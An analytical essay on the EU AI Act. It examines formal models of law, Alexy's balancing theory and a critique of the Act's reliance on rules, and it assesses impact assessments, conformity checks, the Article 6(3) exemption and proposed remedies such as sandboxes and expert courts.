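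In the second paper, *GDPR Auto-Formalization with AI Agents and Human Verification* (2026), Nguyen, Fungwacharakorn and colleagues divided the work among five AI agents. One drafted a set of rules based on a GDPR article, a list of facts and a realistic scenario ending in a yes-or-no legal question. An ordinary program applied the rules to the facts. The other four agents scored the scenario, the form of the rules, the logic and the law respectively, each from 0 to 100. The drafter revised its work until the average score exceeded 70. This threshold is weak protection against legal mistakes, because a draft with three perfect scores and a zero for law would average 75.

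After 400 samples had passed, people selected 120 that seemed clear. Six annotators sorted these into good and bad cases, and a legal expert reviewed their work. Each annotator saw different samples, so there is no measure of how often two of them would have agreed. Nguyen and colleagues do not report how many cases were good. A count would probably have been too favourable, because the samples were chosen for their clarity.

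The system did well when a right depended on a short list of explicit conditions, such as the right to transfer one's data to a competing service. It did badly when the law treats parties differently. In one scenario, an occupational health provider could lawfully process employees' medical data. The system's rules extended that permission to the employer's personnel department, which had no such legal basis. A similar mistake in a model of the AI Act might let a provider's compliance excuse a deployer that had neglected its own duties.

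Another set of rules treated an identity check as a condition for having the right to transfer data, so a person whose identity the company had not yet verified would not have the right. In law the person already has the right, and the check only affects when the company can safely hand over the data. The researchers also noticed that an agent sometimes extracted no facts, which made the program return the expected answer "false" for the wrong reason.

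Even an accurate encoding changes who interprets the law. *Legal interpretation and AI* (Janeček and Sartor, 2026) uses the example of a rule against vehicles in a park. If a programmer adds that bicycles are vehicles, a park official can no longer easily decide that a small child's bicycle is not one. Similarly, a programmer who used average sentence length to define whether instructions for use are "comprehensible" would decide in advance, for every deployer, a question that the Act leaves to authorities and courts.

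### Finding errors in the law itself

Formal models can also reveal the legislator's mistakes. In *Identification of Contradictions in Regulation* (2021), Araszkiewicz, Francesconi and Żurek treat provisions as contradictory when they apply to at least some of the same things and impose conflicting positions on them. A ban on vehicles in a park contradicts a permission for ambulances to enter, because every ambulance is a vehicle. Lawyers would normally resolve this by treating the more specific rule as an exception. A computer can find the conflict only if its vocabulary records that ambulances are vehicles.

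Their real example is a 1985 EU directive under which authorities had to assess a building project's environmental effects before granting planning permission. The British rules allowed an assessment only when the authority granted outline permission, not later when it approved the details. Once encoded, the two duties differ only in timing, with one referring to "planning permission" and the other to "outline planning permission". The computer can detect the mismatch because the vocabulary lists the second concept as narrower than the first. The example comes from a 2006 court judgment, so it illustrates the method but does not show that the method can find unknown contradictions.

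In *Identification of Legislative Errors*, Araszkiewicz, Francesconi and Żurek (2023) later extended the approach to other drafting errors. They added criteria for choosing which provisions to compare and rules for judging whether an interpretation is acceptable. Both are necessary because any encoding reflects one reading of the text, and another reading might remove the apparent error.

A search for contradictions would find some of the AI Act's problems and miss others. A formal model could flag the differing definitions of "safety component" in the Act and the machinery law, but the two laws would contradict each other only if they imposed incompatible requirements on the same component. Until the high-risk classification starts in December 2027, the right to an explanation may exist without anyone having the matching duty. No two provisions conflict here, so a test for contradictions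 would miss the gap. A Hohfeldian map would expose it because such a map requires a duty for every right.

### A compliance system that must judge itself

Araszkiewicz and his co-authors hoped their map would eventually support software for applying the Act and predicting official decisions. They end the paper by noting that this software would itself be subject to the Act and have to reason about whether its own operation was legal, which they call "an interesting paradox".

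This would happen less often under the adopted text than they suggest. The definition of AI excludes programs that only carry out human-written rules, but it may cover programs that draw inferences from encoded legal knowledge. Even if the definition covers it, a tool that a company's lawyers use to check the company's products would not be high-risk under Annex III, unlike software that helps judges apply the law.

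Where the situation does arise, it need not involve a logical contradiction, since courts also apply laws that bind them. But the system's assessment of itself would provide no independent evidence of compliance. If its version of Article 13 omitted the requirement that instructions be comprehensible, it would approve incomprehensible instructions, including its own.

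## Whether the Act's detailed rules can balance rights against innovation

Deciding whether a recruiter's glance at a list of rejected applicants is enough human oversight requires weighing the applicants' interest in a fair decision against the employer's interest in a quick and cheap one. The 2022 workshop paper by Araszkiewicz and colleagues uses legal theory to explain such weighing. Their December 2024 commentary uses that account to argue that the AI Act relies too heavily on rules.

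### Rules, principles and balancing

The American legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin distinguished rules from principles in 1967. A rule applies all or nothing. If a provider must keep its technical documentation for ten years and destroys it after nine, it has broken the rule. A principle, such as equal treatment, counts in favour of a decision, but other principles can outweigh it.

Robert Alexy developed this into a theory of constitutional rights. For Alexy, a principle is a command to realise some value as far as the facts and the rest of the law allow. When two principles collide, both remain valid. The court decides which takes precedence in the circumstances, and its decision becomes a rule for similar cases. Alexy later expressed the comparison as a formula:

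weight = (I₁ × W₁ × R₁) ÷ (I₂ × W₂ × R₂)

I is how severely a decision against a principle would interfere with it (1 for light, 2 for moderate, 4 for serious), W is the principle's importance in the abstract, and R is the reliability of the evidence. Suppose an authority is deciding whether a bank must have a person review every automated refusal of credit. Without reviews, applicants would suffer serious unfairness (4), while reviews would cost the bank a moderate amount (2). If W and R are the same on both sides, the result is 4/2 = 2, which is above 1, so the applicants prevail. If the evidence of unfairness is weak, which Alexy scores as ¼, the result falls to ½ and the bank prevails. The authority must still use its judgement to decide what counts as "serious".

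The 2022 paper's summary of Alexy's theory departs from it in two places. The introduction correctly calls principles "optimization commands", but a later section describes them as optimising the application of rules. In Alexy's theory, principles optimise values themselves, such as privacy. If principles only fine-tuned rules, they could not count against them, and the paper's later criticism of the AI Act depends on principles that can count against rules. The paper also treats every conflict between rules as ending with one of them becoming invalid, whereas Alexy also lets a court resolve the conflict by reading an exception into one.

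### Rights against innovation in the 2021 proposal

Araszkiewicz and colleagues expected most conflicts under the Act to be between protecting fundamental rights and promoting AI innovation. They cited three draft provisions as supporting rights. Article 9(3) required "due consideration" of how the high-risk requirements affect one another, Article 10(2) required "appropriate" data governance, and Article 13(1) required systems to be "sufficiently transparent". They cited draft Article 9(6) as supporting innovation, since under it tests "do not need to go beyond what is necessary" for a system's purpose. They also read the frequent use of "reasonable" and "appropriate" as a limit that protects companies' competitiveness.

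The paper treats the first three provisions as principles, but by its own definitions they look more like rules with open-textured terms. A provider either has appropriate data governance or does not, and the weighing happens when someone decides what is appropriate. The word "appropriate" can also work against companies, since they may have to do more when more is at stake.

The adopted Act drops the sentence that limited testing, but the provision that replaced draft Article 9(3) directs providers to seek "an appropriate balance" when they implement the requirements. Some of the balancing is therefore now in the text.

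The two sides of the conflict also overlap, because the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects the freedom to conduct a business. In the recitals of the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the European Parliament and Council weigh that freedom and freedom of expression against the rights of people depicted in AI-generated sexual images. The resulting ban covers only realistic depictions of identifiable people. It applies to a provider only if the system is meant to produce such images, or foreseeably does so and lacks reasonable safeguards. Legislators can therefore do some of the balancing in advance and write the result into a rule, though this is easier for one narrow and plainly harmful practice than for every use of AI in recruitment.

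### The argument of the December 2024 commentary

The argument in the commentary by Araszkiewicz and colleagues can be set out in five premises and a conclusion:

1. A good law uses means that suit its goals and strikes the best available balance between the values behind it.
2. The AI Act aims to protect fundamental rights and support innovation, and it does so mainly through rules.
3. Rules are predictable but rigid, and badly formulated ones lead to poor results.
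4. Fundamental rights are principles, so someone has to balance them in concrete cases.
5. Impact assessments, guidelines and supervisors are unlikely to achieve that balance.

Companies will therefore have to put great effort into compliance, and the Act may still protect rights poorly or do too little for innovation.

The second premise is only partly right. As the commentary itself notes, the high-risk rules contain open terms such as "reasonably foreseeable risk". Ebers (2024), in *Truly Risk-based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, also points to this openness, but more optimistically. For example, the requirement that human oversight be "commensurate with the risks" leaves room for balancing, because an authority can require less oversight of a simple, predictable program than of one that keeps learning. The Act also leaves data protection and anti-discrimination law in place,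 and courts already weigh competing interests under both.

Most of the argument therefore depends on the fifth premise, for which the commentary gives three grounds. It also warns against defending the Act by comparing it with having no law, since the Act should be compared with better solutions. That is fair, but the commentary doesn't describe an alternative law in enough detail to compare. A law built on principles would have drawbacks too, and Araszkiewicz and his co-authors acknowledge that its application would be open to dispute and vary with the context.

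### Impact assessments, guidelines and case law

The first ground is that the Act's safeguards cannot replace decisions by courts. Article 27 requires some deployers to assess a high-risk system's impact on fundamental rights before they use it. Araszkiewicz and colleagues consider this assessment insufficient. They add that the European Commission's guidelines lack the authority of court rulings and cannot anticipate every use of AI.

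Article 27 is narrower than their brief description suggests. It binds public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and deployers that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. An ordinary private employer that buys recruitment software does not have to carry out the assessment. Deployers it covers must describe how they will use the system, whom it will affect, what the risks are and how they will respond if things go wrong, and they must notify the authority of the results. But Article 27 does not require them to weigh the risks against the benefits, or to give up a system if the assessment is unfavourable.

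The Digital Omnibus makes the exercise more like filling in a form. Deployers may refer to or reuse parts of their data protection assessments, and the AI Office must produce a questionnaire template, including through an automated tool. This saves work but moves the exercise even further from the case-by-case judgement called for in the commentary.

The best reply is that case law is already developing under other laws. In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a case in which a mobile phone company refused a customer a contract after an automated credit check. The court held that people are entitled to an explanation of how such a check used their data. If the company objects that this would reveal trade secrets, a data protection authority or court must balance the interests on both sides. The ruling is very close to what Araszkiewicz and his co-authors ask for, and it came two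 months after their commentary. Guidelines can also have more influence than their legal status suggests. The law firm Jones Day expects the Commission's non-binding guidelines on classification to become a benchmark (*Draft EU Guidelines Clarify When AI Systems Are High-Risk*, 2026). But court cases take years and depend on people willing to bring them, so the first ground is only partly answered.

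Ebers raises the deeper objection that fundamental rights follow a "binary logic" under which an activity is either legal or illegal. If so, treating them as quantities would be a mistake. Alexy's theory can accommodate much of this, because it treats interference with a right as a matter of degree but still gives a yes-or-no answer on whether the interference was lawful. The two views do conflict if, as Ebers also writes, human rights are a non-negotiable minimum.

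### Whether supervisors will demand too much

The second ground concerns incentives. A notified body that is too lenient might lose its authorisation, so it may ask for more than the law requires, and companies may overcomply to avoid criticism. But most high-risk systems never go to a notified body. Article 43, as amended, works as follows:

| High-risk system | Who checks it before it goes on the market |
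|---|---|
| Annex III uses other than biometrics, such as recruitment, credit scoring and education | The provider itself |
| Biometrics, if the provider has fully applied harmonised standards or common specifications | The provider or a notified body, as the provider chooses |
| Biometrics in other cases | A notified body, or a public authority for systems meant for police, immigration or asylum authorities |
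| Products in Section A of Annex I, such as lifts and medical devices | Whoever the product law requires, often a notified body |

The European Parliament and Council have now clarified that adding a high-risk AI component to a product does not by itself oblige the manufacturer to use a notified body. The manufacturer may still choose self-assessment if the product law allows it and the manufacturer has applied harmonised standards or common specifications covering all the AI requirements.

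A provider can usually choose its notified body and pays for the work, which gives the body a commercial reason not to be too strict. The more serious problem for fundamental rights may be that nobody outside the provider checks a recruitment tool before it goes on sale.

Market surveillance authorities can still make heavy demands later, but in interviews and a workshop held in autumn 2025, companies complained more about duplication and uncertainty than about strict supervisors. *“Simplifying” European AI Regulation* (Hacker, Kilian and Costas, 2025) draws on 15 interviews with companies and civil society organisations. The online bank N26 estimated that the Act's conformity assessment overlaps by about 90% with the German banking rules the bank already follows. An industrial engineering company was unsure whether to go beyond the requirements or wait. The head of research at the recruitment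 technology firm Empion said companies that took the Act seriously were at a disadvantage because others ignored it. Jürgen Bering of the Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte, a German civil rights organisation, expected authorities to have too few staff to bring many cases.

The German AI Association supported the study, and the researchers chose interviewees for their variety, so the results do not show how common these views are. The results are consistent with the Digital Omnibus, whose recitals attribute a compliance burden "heavier than expected" to delays in implementation. The commentary's prediction of a heavy burden was therefore correct, but the evidence so far points to a different cause from the one it gave.

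### The exemption in Article 6(3)

The third ground concerns systems that Annex III lists but Article 6(3) exempts. Araszkiewicz and colleagues consider terms such as "narrow procedural task" vague. If authorities read them loosely, companies may put more effort into qualifying for the exemption than into meeting the requirements. If authorities read them strictly, companies may move to countries with fewer restrictions.

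A system can qualify in four ways, which the Act's recitals illustrate:

- It performs a narrow procedural task, such as sorting incoming documents into categories.
- It improves the result of completed human work, for example by polishing the language of a document.
- It detects patterns in earlier decisions or departures from them, such as unusual grades from one teacher, and does not replace or influence the human assessment without proper human review.
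- It prepares for an assessment, for example by translating documents.

However, a system that profiles people never qualifies for the exemption. Profiling means automatically using personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as their work performance or financial situation. Software that ranks job applicants or scores borrowers does this, so the exemption excludes many of the systems that matter most for fundamental rights.

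The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) would close off two further ways of avoiding the rules. A provider could not avoid them simply by requiring a person to approve the output. If a provider split a recruitment tool into one module that extracts applicants' experience and another that ranks them, the Commission would assess the two as one system, so the provider could not claim an exemption for the first.

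An authority can ask for a provider's written reasons for using the Article 6(3) exemption. It can also reclassify a system and fine a provider that misclassified it to avoid the requirements. The Commission had proposed abolishing the registration of exempt systems, but the European Parliament and Council kept it in a simpler form. Evasion is therefore riskier than the commentary suggests, if authorities check.

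The commentary does not discuss another route. Classification under Annex III depends largely on the purpose the provider gives the system. A company could sell a general document assistant without mentioning recruitment, and an employer that then used it to screen applicants could legally become the provider and take on the provider's duties. Under the Digital Omnibus, the original company must normally help the new provider comply, unless it clearly specified that nobody should turn the system into a high-risk one. The employer could then be responsible for a system it did not build and cannot fully examine. Hacker and colleagues found that some companies already present their products in ways that reduce their apparent exposure to the Act.

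The draft guidelines treat the four conditions as a complete list and interpret them narrowly, according to the law firm William Fry's *EU publishes draft guidelines on classification of high risk AI systems*. An Annex III system that meets none of them stays high-risk even if it is harmless. If a system meets one and does no profiling, its provider need not separately assess whether it poses a significant risk, as Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high risk AI system* (2026) explains. The Commission has in effect replaced a question about risk with a checklist, which makes the result easier for companies to predict but is also the rigidity that Araszkiewicz and his co-authors warned about. The consultation on the draft closed on 23 July 2026, and the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded's *Draft high risk guidelines* (2026) reported that the final version was due by the end of the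 year.

The commentary offers no data on compliance costs or relocation. Moving abroad would not free a company from the Act if it still sold its system in the EU, so relocation makes sense mainly for companies willing to give up European customers. Avoiding high-risk products is a more likely response. Some of the companies that Hacker and colleagues interviewed said they already do this, even when they lose business by it, and others described hesitant clients and slower development. These accounts lend some support to the worry about innovation, but they do not show how many products companies abandoned or whether people were better off without them.

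### Two other diagnoses

Ebers, a professor of IT law at the University of Tartu, also thinks the Act is badly balanced, but for a different reason. The Act is meant to match its duties to the level of risk, but Ebers thinks it often fails to, because it relies on fixed lists with little empirical evidence behind them and gives too little weight to the benefits of AI. EU law on medical devices, for example, lets a manufacturer justify a risk by showing that the benefits outweigh it. An opaque but very accurate diagnostic system could pass that test, though it is unclear whether the AI Act allows the same trade-off.

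Ebers is more hopeful that the Act's problems can be fixed. The Commission can issue guidelines and amend the list of high-risk uses, and standards bodies can add detail. CCIA Europe, a technology industry association, supported the research, which Ebers describes as independent. The disagreement with Araszkiewicz and his co-authors is smaller than it seems. Guidelines may well be enough to stop an authority from demanding machine-learning safeguards for a simple program, but they are much less suited to deciding whether a particular applicant suffered discrimination.

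The legal scholar Nathalie Smuha and colleagues criticised the 2021 proposal from the other direction in *How the EU Can Achieve Legally Trustworthy AI* (2021). According to the 2022 workshop paper, they found that it protected fundamental rights too weakly and did not treat them as claims with "enhanced moral and legal status". The adopted Act meets part of this criticism with impact assessments, a right to complain to an authority and a right to an explanation. But it still protects rights mainly by requiring companies to reduce risks to them, which Ebers also considers a poor approach.

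### Sandboxes, mediation and expert courts

Araszkiewicz and colleagues propose three remedies. The first is to expand regulatory sandboxes, in which companies develop and test AI systems under an authority's supervision before selling them. The sandboxes would include hypothetical scenarios that simulate how affected people and authorities might behave. For instance, a bank could test whether rejected borrowers understood its explanations well enough to challenge a mistake.

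This could reveal problems early, but simulated borrowers behave as their designers expect. The exercise would be more convincing if people from the affected groups took part. Its results would also have no authority as precedents, the weakness Araszkiewicz and his co-authors see in guidelines. The Digital Omnibus gave member states an extra year, until 2 August 2027, to have a sandbox running.

Their second remedy is to encourage negotiation and mediation instead of formal administrative proceedings where possible, with the stated aim of reducing "overly stringent demands" on high-risk systems. A quick agreement to correct a system may well be better than years of litigation over a fine. But if the authority and a bank settle a case about credit scoring, the rejected borrowers take no part in the negotiation. The authority is supposed to protect them, yet it also has an interest in closing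 the case cheaply. The commentary does not say who would represent them.

Equality bodies and consumer organisations are obvious candidates. The Act already lets public bodies that protect fundamental rights obtain documentation about high-risk systems, but it gives them no role in such negotiations. Private settlements would also worsen the shortage of case law criticised in the commentary, because they would produce no precedents. Publishing the terms and letting affected people challenge them in court would reduce both problems, but it would make settlements slower and less attractive to companies.

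The third proposal, expert court panels with fast procedures, fits the commentary's argument best, because courts can balance rights in concrete cases and give reasons that others can follow. But panels in 27 countries might reach different conclusions, and referring a question to the Court of Justice for a common answer usually takes more than a year.

The panels could use AI tools that comply with the Act. According to Wolters Kluwer's *We Still Need to Talk About the EU AI Act* (2026), the draft guidelines would make a tool high-risk if it drafted decisions or suggested how precedents apply to the facts, but not if it only transcribed hearings or organised evidence. Tools used in mediation would usually not be high-risk, because the outcome does not in itself bind the parties. The same software could therefore be subject to fewer safeguards in mediation than in court, even if the mediation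 settled the same dispute.

The panels would also need people to bring cases, but the Act gives affected people no general right to sue the provider or deployer. Unless national law filled that gap, the panels might mostly hear companies challenging the authorities' decisions.
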